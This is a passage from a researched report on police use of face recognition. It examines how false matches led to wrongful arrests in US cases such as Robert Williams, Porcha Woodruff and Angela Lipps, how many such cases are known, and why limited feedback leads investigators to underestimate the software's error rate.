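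The numbers for the two groups of strangers are invented, and nobody has followed the same candidates from the search to the witness to measure the overlap in real cases, but there is evidence that it exists. Reviewers in the Homeland Security study were more likely to accept false matches that the algorithms had scored higher. Witnesses at Notre Dame more often picked the lookalikes from the largest gallery, who also had the highest scores on average. Howard and colleagues suggest that the same facial features may mislead both people and algorithms. Mueller and colleagues note Carragher and Hancock's finding that people tend to make mistakes on the same pairs that are difficult for software.

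However, the overlap is far from complete. In Mueller's experiment, the correlation between people's ratings of likeness and the software's scores was only about 0.5 for pairs showing the same person. It was weaker still for pairs showing different people, though there were only 16 of those. People also use features that an algorithm may ignore, such as scars and tattoos, and a scar that appears in only one of two photos can be a good reason to reject a match. Some of these cues mislead people. Participants at Notre Dame sometimes rejected real photos of the culprit because his hairstyle was different.

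Combining the judgments of people and software can work very well because they make partly different mistakes. In the test that UNSW describes, combining one examiner's answers with the best algorithm's gave a perfect score. But the examiner and the algorithm had judged the same pairs of faces separately. In a police search, the reviewer sees only the faces that the software has already selected, which are the ones most likely to look like a match.

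A second reviewer or another witness would help less than the multiplication suggests, for the same reason. But evidence unrelated to the suspect's face keeps its full weight however close the lookalike is, because a stranger who resembles the culprit is no more likely than anyone else to have had his phone near the scene or to have left a fingerprint there. Indiana now requires some evidence besides the face search before police may hold a lineup. An officer who stops somebody after a street camera alert can ask for a name and a document, which may be one reason false alerts in London have ended in short conversations.

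## How false matches became wrongful arrests

US police have arrested at least 15 people because of a wrong face recognition result, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents some of them in court. The public knows only the outline of most of these cases. But a few lawsuits have forced police to hand over records and testify, so we can see how the people who were supposed to check the matches came to accept false ones.

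Police in the United States need probable cause to arrest someone, which is enough evidence to reasonably believe that the person committed a crime. Their own policies generally do not accept a face search as enough. The Michigan State Police (MSP) guide *FR Frequently Asked Questions* describes a search result as only an investigative lead, which detectives must follow up before deciding on an arrest.

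### The ninth of 243 faces

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit, and 15 months later police arrested Robert Williams for the theft. The most detailed account of the face recognition search is *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023). Williams's lawyers paid King, a face recognition researcher, for the report, but its facts come from police records and sworn testimony.

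The store's security firm gave the Detroit police three stills from a video. The thief's face was poorly lit, filmed at an angle, partly hidden by a baseball cap and captured in few pixels. The police forwarded the stills to the Michigan State Police, where an examiner chose one, cropped it and ran the search. The gallery held about 49 million photos, including current and expired Michigan driver's license photos, arrest photos and some prison photos. Two algorithms searched it, one from ROC and one from NEC, and each returned 243 candidates. An expired license photo of Williams was ninth on ROC's list.

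The other results should have raised doubts. Williams's current license photo was also in the gallery, but neither algorithm returned it, and NEC's also missed the expired one. With two photos and two algorithms, there were four chances for a photo of him to make a list of 243, and only one did. MSP also sent the image to an FBI system that returns either 50 candidates or none, and it returned none. These results didn't prove that Williams was innocent, because a poor image can push the right person off a list and he may not have been in the FBI's gallery, but the match was a very weak basis for a case.

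The examiner, Jennifer Coulson, explained her method in *The videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023). She compares the probe with one candidate at a time, looking at details such as the corners of the eyes, the nostrils and the borders of the lips. If the probe is sharp, she usually expects to find the person among the top 25 candidates. If it is poor, she typically continues to about the 150th candidate. She could not say how many faces she had looked at that day. When Williams's lawyer said that her search had "identified" his client, she objected to the word.

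An examiner who looks further down the list may find a culprit with a low score, but she also has more chances to err. Suppose she wrongly accepts only one stranger in 100. If she compares 150 strangers with the probe and her errors are independent, she has a 78% chance of accepting at least one.

MSP rated the probe image "poor" in its records and listed eight features as hidden or not visible, including the hairline, ears, eyebrows and jawline. Coulson found several other features consistent with Williams's photo and reported him as a lead. A supervisor approved her decision four minutes after receiving the photos. The Detroit unit that had requested the search passed the lead to the detective without comparing the faces itself.

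More than four months later, police put Williams's photo in a lineup of six. The witness worked for Shinola's security contractor and had seen the thief only in the same video. The lineup was therefore another comparison of Williams's photo with that poor footage, made by someone with less training than Coulson, rather than a test of anyone's memory of the crime.

Police arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and daughters and held him for 30 hours, according to ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. Three days after his release, the detective concluded he was not the man in the video. The prosecutor's office dropped the charges and apologized, according to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*. In his lawsuit, Williams alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate who approved the arrest by leaving out facts that would have shown how unreliable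 the search and the lineup were.

### Two lineups that could not show the difference

After this arrest, Detroit's police told reporters that they now used face recognition only for violent crimes. That rule would have excluded the watch theft, but not the robbery and carjacking for which they arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023. According to Argueta and colleagues, a search with an image from surveillance video had returned an old booking photo of her. Police put a different photo of her in the lineup, from an old driver's license, although a newer license photo existed, and the victim picked her.

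Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the victim's description of the culprit did not mention a pregnancy. Neither old photo could have shown that she was pregnant, but an officer who had met her before requesting a warrant would have noticed immediately. Police held her in a cell for 11 hours, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, and the charges were later dropped.

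In April 2025, New York's police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect, according to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU. In this case too, a photo lineup had followed the face recognition search. The software crops and resizes each face before comparing it, so it has no information about height, and face photos do not show a witness how tall anyone is either. Both steps therefore missed the clearest difference between the two men, and only someone who compared the suspect's description with Williams himself could have caught it.

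### A fake ID in Fargo

The Fargo case began when a woman used a fake ID in a series of bank thefts in North Dakota. An investigator in neighboring West Fargo ran a face search based on the ID, and the software returned a social media photo of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. Fargo detective Lucas Heck then requested a warrant. This account comes from Lipps's complaint, as summarized in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

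The photo on a fake ID may not show the person who carries it, so even a correct match could have led police to the wrong woman. But they also had surveillance footage of the suspect in the banks. Lipps alleges that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from the suspect's, and that she had never been to North Dakota.

Officers arrested her in July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbor's children. She spent several months in a Tennessee jail while the state dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated case, so the false match does not account for all her time in custody. North Dakota then held her on a $100,000 bond that she could not pay. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch* reports that her bank records showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She left jail on Christmas Eve, after the charges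 were dropped. By then she had lost her home and her car.

Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million in September 2026. The city denies all her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). Police chief Dave Zibolski, who was about to retire, had told reporters in March that there had been "investigative errors" and that detectives should not have used the face recognition tool. The city can accept that its detectives made mistakes and still argue that they did not break the law.

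### A "regular" who lived 300 miles away

In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. An employee of the Jacksonville sheriff ran grainy surveillance photos through FACES, a system that the Pinellas County sheriff operates with Idemia's algorithms. Biometric Update reported that 263 local police departments were using FACES by mid-2022. The search returned Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, with a similarity score of 93 percent, which is easily mistaken for a probability.

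Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant, and he says he told police he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. According to ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), a McDonald's employee had described the suspect as a "regular," and a search of license plate readers had not found Dillon's car near the restaurant around the time of the incident. The ACLU alleges that police concealed these facts from the court when they applied for the warrant. The lack of plate records is only weak evidence that he was elsewhere, since a driver can avoid the cameras or use another car. But it's hard to see how he could have been a regular when he lived five hours away.

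The police reply that they had more evidence than the search. They say two witnesses picked Dillon from a group of similar photos, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. The ACLU mentions only one witness. Even if there were two, the second adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same resemblance could have misled both.

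Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. He pledged the title to his truck to pay his bond. Prosecutors cleared him after he sent them text messages showing that he had spent the day of the crime at work. He sued in June 2026.

### An alert from a casino

Jason Killinger's case started with a live camera system rather than a detective's search. In September 2023, the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, matched his face to that of a man on its watchlist, and a police officer arrested him. The officer, Jager, testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened. He said a match of this kind required corroboration and he had none, according to Killinger's complaint as quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance* (Burt, 2026) reports that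 the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, have since taken up his case.

London's police say their false alerts from street cameras led only to short conversations. The officer in Reno could also speak to the man in front of him, but arrested him anyway. Having an officer check an alert before making an arrest prevents a wrongful arrest only if the officer is willing to conclude that the software is wrong.

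### Where the arrests could have stopped

These cases mostly follow the same course. Someone submits an image, the software finds a close lookalike in a large gallery, and a reviewer or witness confirms the likeness. A detective then gets a warrant without finding out where the suspect was at the time of the crime. The evidence that clears him usually comes from him or his lawyer, after the arrest. The table lists four of the cases above and three others.

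| Person arrested | What police relied on besides the search | Evidence against the match | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Oliver, Detroit, 2019 | Lineup | Tattoos covering his arms | More than two days |
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | Lineup witness who had seen only the video | Absent from the second algorithm's list | 30 hours |
| Kimberlee Williams, Oklahoma, 2021 | Detectives' own comparison of photos | Social media posts that placed her in Oklahoma | Six months |
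| Randal Reid, Georgia, 2022 | Nothing | Phone records that placed him in Georgia | Six days |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | Lineup | Eight months pregnant | 11 hours |
| Robert Dillon, Florida, 2024 | Lineup | Suspect was a "regular" at a distant restaurant | One night |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, 2025 | Disputed in court | Bank records that placed her in Tennessee | July to Christmas Eve, partly for another matter |

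The three people wanted in another state spent the longest in jail, because police had to transfer them or a distant office had to withdraw its warrant. A search of national or internet photos is more likely than a search of local mugshots to return someone from another state. Large galleries can therefore lead to longer jail stays after a false match, in addition to producing closer lookalikes.

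The first chance to prevent a wrongful arrest came before the search, when an examiner could have rejected the image. In Oliver's case, Detroit police searched with a distorted still from a victim's phone that did not clearly show the thief's face, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. After the search, detectives could have looked for evidence that did not depend on the face. New Jersey police arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else, Yu and Wessler report.

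A judge could also have refused the warrant, but only if the police had explained where the name came from. In Reid's case, a Louisiana detective found him with Clearview AI but wrote in the affidavit that the information came from "a credible source," according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. A detective in Baton Rouge then used that identification to obtain a second warrant for a similar theft. Both warrants relied on the same search, but anyone who saw them would have thought that two police forces independently suspected Reid.

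The case against Kimberlee Williams also looked stronger as it passed from office to office. After someone made fraudulent withdrawals at bank branches in Maryland, an investigator at the bank's headquarters sent the suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The bank told police in one Maryland county that the name came from face recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. It wrote to police in two other counties that the suspect had been "recognized" and was already a suspect in the first county's investigation. They could not have known from this message that the evidence was a face search run by an unidentified person.

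### How many cases there are

The ACLU keeps the most widely cited count of these wrongful arrests. Yu and Wessler listed 14 people in spring 2026, and the ACLU gave the total as 15 in June. The fifteenth was probably a North Carolina man whose arrest by the Jacksonville sheriff had just come to light. He had spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children. Biometric Update called Dillon the fifteenth, but Yu and Wessler had already listed him.

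The number of known cases is now probably at least 16. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective who had arrested him for check fraud after a face search, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Kentucky was not among the ten states on the ACLU's list in June. Other cases are disputed. Biometric Update's *Detroit police sued over alleged facial recognition use in another wrongful arrest* reports that a woman is suing the city over an arrest she attributes to face recognition, which the police say they did not use.

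The count of known wrongful arrests has risen quickly, from seven in early 2025 (Franklin Observer, *After a Bad Start in Boston in 2013*) to the 14 on the ACLU's list. Much of the increase came from people learning about old cases, since 11 of the 14 arrests had happened by the end of 2024. The arrests took place between 2019 and 2025 at a fairly steady rate of one to three a year, so the higher count does not mean that wrongful arrests have become more frequent.

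Most cases come to light when the person arrested finds a lawyer or a journalist takes an interest. Robert Williams's arrest was the first to be publicly reported, although police had arrested Parks and Oliver before him. Kimberlee Williams's case became public about five years after her arrest. If a warrant mentions only "a credible source," the person in jail may never learn that police used a face search and so cannot complain about it.

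In January 2025, a Washington Post investigation uncovered two more wrongful arrests. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* reports that the investigation found US police regularly arrested people based on face recognition alone. In all eight wrongful arrests the Post examined, police had skipped at least one basic investigative step, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026). Guariglia's *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (2025) cites the findings as a reason to ban police use of the technology, since officers routinely ignore the rule that a result is only a lead.

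Poor records make it hard to find more cases by examining police files. Coulson testified that she writes a report on a comparison only if it produces a lead, so she writes none for the faces she rejects. Biometric Update, citing Wired, reports that the Florida system that returned Dillon is not audited for misuse. A reporter trying to learn how frequently these searches go wrong would often have to reconstruct them first.

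### Software or detectives

The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which Dillon is also suing, blames the officer who arrested him. It says that face recognition results are "never 'matches'" and that the officer was wrong to find probable cause. According to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, the office attributes the arrest to "a people problem" rather than a failure of the software. The office also says its agreement with the Jacksonville Beach police required them to train officers before they used the system.

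This argument has considerable merit. The software searched for similar faces and found them, and a few phone calls would probably have cleared Dillon, Reid and Lipps. The officer who arrested Killinger accepts the blame. These cases also don't show that the software is "glitchy," as Wessler calls it. FACES had correctly identified Dillon in an earlier case, according to Gulf Coast News, although one success doesn't establish its accuracy either.

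But without the search, police in Jacksonville Beach would have had no reason to suspect a man from Fort Myers. His resemblance to the culprit, which led the software to select him, also made the lineup less reliable. The police also had rules against relying on a search alone, but some officers ignored them. According to the complaint, the detective in Osorio's case worked for a department whose policy treated face recognition only as a source of leads. If officers often treat a lead as proof, a police force has to include that behavior when it estimates how often its searches will harm someone.

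The known cases also lead us to overestimate how many false matches a careful detective would catch. Almost all of them include obvious evidence of innocence, such as a home in another state or a visible pregnancy, which is partly why we know about them. An innocent man who lived near the store and spent the evening alone would have had much more trouble proving the match wrong. He might have pleaded guilty or gone to prison, and his case would then count as a success for the software.

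### New rules in Detroit and Indiana

Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit on 28 June 2024. The city's police must now have independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they arrest anyone found through a face search. A lineup that follows such a search is not enough, according to Biometric Update's *Michigan to adopt strongest laws in the US on police use*. That headline is misleading, since the settlement binds only the city's police. The settlement also requires officer training in the technology's risks and an audit of every case since 2017 in which the police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

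Indiana's law, which took effect in 2026, applies one step earlier. After a face search, police "may not conduct a lineup unless there is other evidence" that the suspect committed the crime. The American Psychological Association's guidelines on eyewitnesses also recommend having evidence against a person before showing his photo to a witness. Argueta and colleagues list nine wrongful arrests that involved a lineup and think such a law might have prevented many of the known cases.

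A rule about lineups would not have prevented the arrests of Reid, Killinger or Kimberlee Williams, because police did not need a lineup to arrest them. Detroit's requirement would have covered them, because it applies to the arrest itself. The ruling in Osorio's case has a similar effect, although it comes after the harm. Judge S. Chad Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI." He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects US police from such lawsuits.

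Detroit's police have almost stopped using face recognition. They ran 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, and only one of those nine produced a lead. They still defend it as a source of leads in violent crimes, according to BridgeDetroit. Fewer searches will mean fewer wrongful arrests, even if each search is as risky as before. The city may also lose some correct identifications, but the number of searches does not show how many.

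### What individual cases can prove

The wrongful arrests are also anecdotes. They are better documented than most, but people know about them because something went wrong, so they are not a fair sample of searches.

A single case can still refute the claim that human review always catches a false match. A detailed case such as Robert Williams's also shows how the failure happened, so a police force can fix a weak step without knowing how often it fails. Detroit police could see from his case that a witness who has only watched the video should not take part in a lineup.

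We can't calculate how likely a search is to end in a wrongful arrest from the 15 known wrongful arrests, because there is no national count of searches. If US police had run 10,000 searches, the rate would be one in about 670, but if they had run a million, it would be one in about 67,000. Fifteen is also a minimum, because it leaves out errors that nobody discovered.

Detroit comes closest to having a rate because it publishes how many searches it runs. In the four years given above, it ran 273 searches, and one is known to have led to a wrongful arrest, Woodruff's. A single case is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 10,000 to one in 50. That range covers only errors that came to light, and Detroit may not be typical, since it attracted attention because of its wrongful arrests. The share of arrests after a face search that were wrong would be more useful, but calculating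 it requires knowing how many people the police arrested and which of them were innocent.

The list is also weak evidence about why most of the people on it are Black. In NIST's tests, many algorithms produced more false matches for some groups than for others. But all nine of Detroit's requests in 2025 were for Black men, so any man wrongly matched would most likely have been Black even if the software had the same false match rate for every group. To separate the two causes, we would need the number of searches and errors for each group.

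Success stories have the same limits. After ten detainees escaped from a New Orleans jail, a private camera network recognized one of them and police recaptured him. This shows that face recognition can find a fugitive in a city, but not how many other people the cameras wrongly flagged.

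## Why users see fewer errors than there are

Lawyers and reporters uncovered most of the known wrongful arrests. The officers behind the searches often learned of the mistake late or not at all, and they hear even less about wrong leads that never end in an arrest. An investigator can therefore use face recognition for years, remember every case honestly, and still badly misjudge how often it errs.

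### What the investigator hears back

In this section, a lead is a candidate whom a reviewer has approved and sent to a detective. If the lead is right, the detective usually finds out. For example, the suspect confesses or has the stolen goods at home, and the case ends in a charge. The detective will probably remember the case, and his commander may mention it to the press.

When face recognition points to the wrong man, the detective usually finds nothing that connects him with the crime and turns to other work. The detective doesn't have to establish that the man is innocent before stopping, and may go on suspecting him, since guilty people often leave no evidence either. The file then shows an unsolved case, with no record of a face recognition error.

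When a search fails to find the culprit, the detective usually can't tell whether the software missed a matching photo or the gallery never contained one, so he has no particular reason to blame the software.

Even a wrongful arrest, which should be the easiest error to notice, is often discovered in another office. Angela Lipps was arrested in Tennessee on a North Dakota warrant, and months passed before the charges against her were dropped. A prosecutor who drops a case may not tell the detective why. If an innocent defendant pleads guilty to get out of jail, the police will count the face recognition lead as a success.

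The person who approves a match may hear the least about whether it was right. In Britain, an operator verifies a match and passes it to the investigating officers, according to the parliamentary research service POST. Michigan's examiners also send their leads to detectives elsewhere. Unless the investigators report back, an operator can approve thousands of faces without learning which were right. Lack of feedback may be one reason long-serving passport staff did no better than newer colleagues in the tests by White's team.

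Officers working with street cameras get much better feedback, because they can stop the person and ask for a name. This lets police count false alerts. London's force reported "just one false alert" among almost half a million faces in a pilot in Croydon, but had not released the full evaluation, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. Police still don't find out about wanted people who walk past without setting off an alert.

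### A thousand leads

Suppose a police force follows up 1,000 leads, of which 700 are right and 300 are wrong.

| What happens to the lead | Right leads | Wrong leads | What the investigator concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge that stands | 600 | 5 | The lead was right |
| Charge that another office drops months later | 0 | 10 | The lead was right |
| Evidence clears the person before any charge | 0 | 15 | The lead was wrong |
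| Investigator gives up without an answer | 100 | 270 | Nothing |
| Total | 700 | 300 | |

The investigators remember 615 successes and 15 errors, an error rate of 2.4% among the cases in which they think they know the answer. The true error rate across all leads is 30%. Most of the errors they don't know about are among the 370 leads they gave up on, 73% of which were wrong.

We can write the error that investigators see as a formula. Let e be the share of leads that are wrong, n the share of wrong leads that investigators notice, c the share of wrong leads that they take for successes, and r the share of right leads that end in a charge. Then

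error seen = e × n / [e × n + e × c + (1 − e) × r]

In the example, e is 30%, n and c are 5% each, and r is 86%. If 60% of the software's leads were wrong and the other shares stayed the same, investigators would see an error rate of about 7% and still think it a good tool. If e stayed at 30% but they noticed half of their wrong leads instead of one in 20, they would see an error rate of about 20%, which is much closer to the truth. Their view of the software's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many mistakes they find out about, and a police force that starts to follow up its abandoned leads may think its software has suddenly become worse.

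These numbers are invented, and real ones would differ between police forces. The 5% could be far too low for a unit that checks alibis first.

The 270 abandoned leads may have done little harm in their own cases. Each took some hours of work, and the detective was right to drop it. But he will still have the same impression of the software in the next case. If that case has no other evidence, someone who thinks that 2% of leads are wrong will be almost certain that the suspect is guilty, when, judging by the software's record, the chance is only 70%.

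### What New York's police have said

James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, defended police face recognition in the New York Times in June 2019. He wrote that detectives had requested 7,024 face searches in 2018, and that the unit that ran them had returned possible matches in 1,851 cases, which led to 998 arrests.

This is better evidence than a few solved cases because it starts from all the requests, but it still reveals little about errors. The 5,173 requests that produced no match include both culprits who weren't in the gallery and culprits whom the software or the reviewer missed. Another 853 possible matches had not led to an arrest. O'Neill noted that some of those investigations were still open and that some suspects were still at large, but wrong matches would be in this group too. Some of the 998 arrests may also have been mistakes. The error rate among possible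 matches could be close to zero if none of the 853 were wrong, but would be at least 46% if all of them were.

The department later put similar figures for 2019 on its website and said it knew of no case in which police in the city had falsely arrested someone on the basis of a face match. In February 2025, council member Tiffany Cabán complained that the page's statistics had not changed since 2019 (citymeetings.nyc, *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches*, 2025).

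Whether a police department knows of false arrests depends on who tells it. The Legal Aid Society, which defends people who cannot afford a lawyer, says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the past five years, according to The Chief. Its lawyers work in one city, yet their count is about half the ACLU's national count of 15. The two lists may overlap.

The police have also said for years that they do not make arrests based on a match alone. In 2019 a spokesperson, Denise Moroney, said this had never happened, according to techyes.pages.dev's *Nypd facial recognition altered faces privacy*. In September 2025 a spokesperson said that officers "cannot and will never make an arrest solely using" the technology, according to Amsterdam News' *Probe NYPD misuse of facial recognition, Legal Aid urges inspector general* (2025).

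A police force that says it never relies on a face recognition match alone is describing its procedure, though people may hear a claim about accuracy. The statement was consistent with Trevis Williams's arrest, because a witness had picked his photo after the search. A force could arrest the wrong man every week and still truthfully say this, as long as a lineup took place between the match and each arrest.

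New York's police may once have known more about their error rate. Amnesty International and the campaign group S.T.O.P. concluded from more than 2,700 documents the department disclosed that it stopped tracking the technology's accuracy in 2015 because the error rate was too high. Both groups want a ban, and their summary gives neither the rate nor the kind of error. If they read the documents correctly, though, the department stopped keeping the one record that could have supported or refuted its later assurances. The Intercept's *NYPD refuses to disclose information about its face recognition program* (2017) reports that in January 2017 the department told researchers it could find no records in answer to their detailed requests, which covered training and audits among other things.

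Some searches also happen outside the unit that keeps the official count. Legal Aid Society (2025) describes a case in which that unit reported "no match" and a detective uploaded a possible match a few hours later. Internal records showed that the possible match came from a different police unit. In another case, the fire department ran the search and obtained driver's license records for the police. These are defense lawyers' accounts, but they show how a detective could receive a wrong lead without the official unit recording an error.

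### Craig's 96 percent

Experience can also make a system look worse than it is, as the Detroit police chief's remark that the software alone would misidentify people 96% of the time shows. He was talking about an earlier stage than the New York spokespeople were. Anyone who looks at raw search results sees mostly wrong faces, because an investigative search returns hundreds of candidates and at most a few can be photos of the culprit. Someone who hears only about the cases that end in a charge learns of hardly any wrong matches.

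His figure is misleading because many of the failures may have been searches for people who weren't in the database. A listener could easily conclude that the software is nearly worthless at telling faces apart, which NIST's tests refute.

The small number of known wrongful arrests can also make the human checks look better than they are. If the software is wrong 96% of the time and the public knows of only a few wrongful arrests, the reviewers and detectives seem to catch almost every error. But most of those wrong faces look nothing like the culprit and take no skill to reject, and we don't know how many close lookalikes they failed to reject.

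### What officers believe

Hardly anyone has asked police officers how accurate they think face recognition is. Researchers have surveyed the public in several countries, but there seems to be no large survey that asks investigators how often their leads are wrong and compares their answers with a count of actual errors. There is good reason to expect officers to underestimate the error rate, but no direct measurement of how much they do.

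*Biometrics* (2026), by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports that some officers have called an unverified result a "100% match." But Jennifer Coulson, the Michigan examiner, refused to accept that her search had "identified" Robert Williams. She knew how poor the image was, whereas a detective who receives a name with a license photo attached sees little of that uncertainty.

The British police inspectorate came closer to testing what investigators understand. Its November 2026 report on searches made after a crime found that some investigators did not know that a result is intelligence that calls for further inquiries, not evidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which follows the Guardian's account, adds that some investigators did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a small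 number of cases, officers relied so heavily on results that they took inappropriate action.

Detectives find out that a face recognition match is wrong when they look for other evidence to corroborate it. An officer who skips this step loses the chance to discover the error, so the investigators who trust the software most will notice the fewest of its errors.

### What the audits found

After tests found bias in the software used for British police searches, the government wrote in *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* that the police were "confident that established training, processes and operational practices protect the public" from that bias. To its credit, the government said in the same statement that it had asked for an inspection.

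The inspectors then found weaknesses in those safeguards. Besides the investigators who misunderstood the results, they found users who had uploaded blurred images or images with several faces. They also reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. These findings show that the police's confidence was no substitute for checking, but they don't show how often the problems occurred. Words like "some investigators" do not give a rate, even when compared with the 291,341 searches mentioned in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026).

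In a report published on 17 November 2026, the inspector general for the police at New York's Department of Investigation concluded that the force largely complied with the city's law on disclosing surveillance technology but had gaps in its face recognition policies and procedures, The Chief reports. The police's Facial Identification Section did about 26,000 analyses in 2025, according to CaraComp. Police rules require a second member of the team to look at a match and a supervisor to approve it before detectives receive it. In about a third of the Intelligence Division's searches, no supervisor gave that approval.

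CaraComp puts the number of unchecked searches at about 8,700, a third of 26,000. This is right only if the Intelligence Division ran all 26,000, as CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) states. The company's later article attributes them to the Facial Identification Section, in which case the number of unchecked searches is unknown. The one-third share is therefore safer to quote than the count.

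When a review is skipped, a wrong match can get through, and the department loses a chance to measure errors. If supervisors reviewed every match and recorded the ones they rejected, the department would know how often they disagreed with its analysts. This count would miss any lookalike who fooled both, but it wouldn't depend on how the case ended.

The investigators also found that police had used public photos of celebrities as stand-ins for suspects, against the department's policy. The software then looks for people who resemble the celebrity, so a lead can be right only if the culprit also resembles the celebrity. Unless the police record which searches used a stand-in, the wrong leads from those searches become part of everyone's impression of the software.

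We can't work out how many matches were wrong from the 26,000 searches or the missing approvals, as CaraComp rightly points out. The report made 17 recommendations. The inspector general's office, OIG-NYPD, had already examined the police's surveillance technology in November 2022, but it could not audit how they ran face searches, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*. Daily Dot reported that the police rejected 14 of the 15 recommendations the office made under the disclosure law, including two on how they used and audited face recognition.

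Other authorities have found similar gaps. A review found that Scotland's police held almost no data on their use of the technology, according to Computer Weekly. Britain's data protection regulator audited five forces in England and Wales and found that they complied better with the rules for live cameras than with those for searches after a crime, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. In the United States, managers at some federal agencies did not track which systems their employees were using, according to Biometric Update's *GAO finds fed agencies ignorant about basic police biometric programs*. Those agencies therefore could not count the errors the systems made.

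### Learning about rare events

Even complete feedback would not guarantee a good estimate, because people who learn from experience tend to give rare events too little weight. In an experiment published in 2004 by Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev, some participants read the odds of two gambles. Others had to discover the odds by pressing two buttons on a screen as often as they liked, and each press showed one possible result. Then everyone chose a gamble.

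People chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who had read the odds, 36% took the risk, compared with 72% of those who had learned by pressing buttons.

Small samples explain much of the difference. Participants typically pressed about 15 times, seven or eight times per button. Someone who presses a button seven times, with a 10% risk of loss each time, has a 48% chance of never seeing a loss. Participants also gave more weight to the outcomes they had seen last.

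A detective is in a similar position. If he receives 20 leads a year from the force in the example above, about six will be wrong, but he has a 74% chance of noticing none of them that year. A colleague may notice two and think the software is unreliable.

The comparison has limits. The participants were playing for small stakes, and the buttons gave them a fair sample. A detective who works for decades will see many more cases, which would solve the problem of small samples but not that of selective feedback. In the example, wrong leads are common but seem rare because the investigators learn the truth about so few of them. Someone who remembered all 1,000 leads perfectly would still arrive at 2.4%.

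The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth analyzed this second problem in 1978. An employer who hires the applicants he thinks are best sees how they perform, but not how the applicants he rejected would have performed. If most applicants are competent, most of his hires will succeed even if his judgment is poor, and their success will make him more confident in it. Similarly, a reviewer of face recognition matches learns, at best, what happened to the people he approved, and doesn't find out if someone he rejected was the culprit.

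Police, unlike the employer, can also receive false confirmation of a mistake. If the software suggests a lookalike and a witness picks that person from a lineup, the detective will remember the choice as independent confirmation that the software was right.

### What experienced users do know

An investigator's experience is still useful. NIST tests algorithms on standard sets of photos, and no benchmark covers the camera above a particular shop's door, the age of the mugshots in a county's database or the kind of offender a unit deals with. A detective who works with these every day may know that one store's pictures are always too dark, or that most members of a local gang come from out of state and won't be in the database. That detective could predict a failed search better than someone who had read only the test results.

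Users may also notice a change before anyone measures it. If an update fills the candidate lists with people of the wrong age or sex, reviewers will see it the same morning, while the next benchmark may be months away. A police force would be wrong to ignore the reviewers' complaints just because its vendor ranks highly.

In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, a leading critic of expert intuition, and Gary Klein, a leading defender of it, tried to agree on when to trust experts. They concluded that experts develop real skill when their work contains regular patterns and they have the chance to learn them, which takes prompt and clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters can learn this way, but people who forecast distant political events mostly cannot, however confident they feel.

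Face searches include some tasks with quick feedback and others with little. A reviewer sees at once whether a photo produces sensible candidates, so years of practice should teach him which images are worth submitting. He rarely learns for certain whether a close resemblance was the right man. Coulson looks much further down the list when the photo is poor, probably because she has real knowledge of how blur affects the rankings. But if detectives seldom told her how their cases ended, she could have learned only where on the list she tended to find faces she accepted, and some of those may have been the wrong people.

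An investigator therefore deserves more trust when he says that a certain gas station's camera never produces a usable face than when he says that the software is almost never wrong about a good photo. He has seen the camera's results every time, but he knows whether the software was right only in the cases where somebody found out.

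## How to measure the error of a system already in use

British police have been able to search their national database by face since 2013, and they ran more than half a million such searches between 2018 and 2024. Tests with known answers revealed that the software wrongly returned Black women far more often than white men. As far as the public record shows, none of the people running the searches had noticed this.

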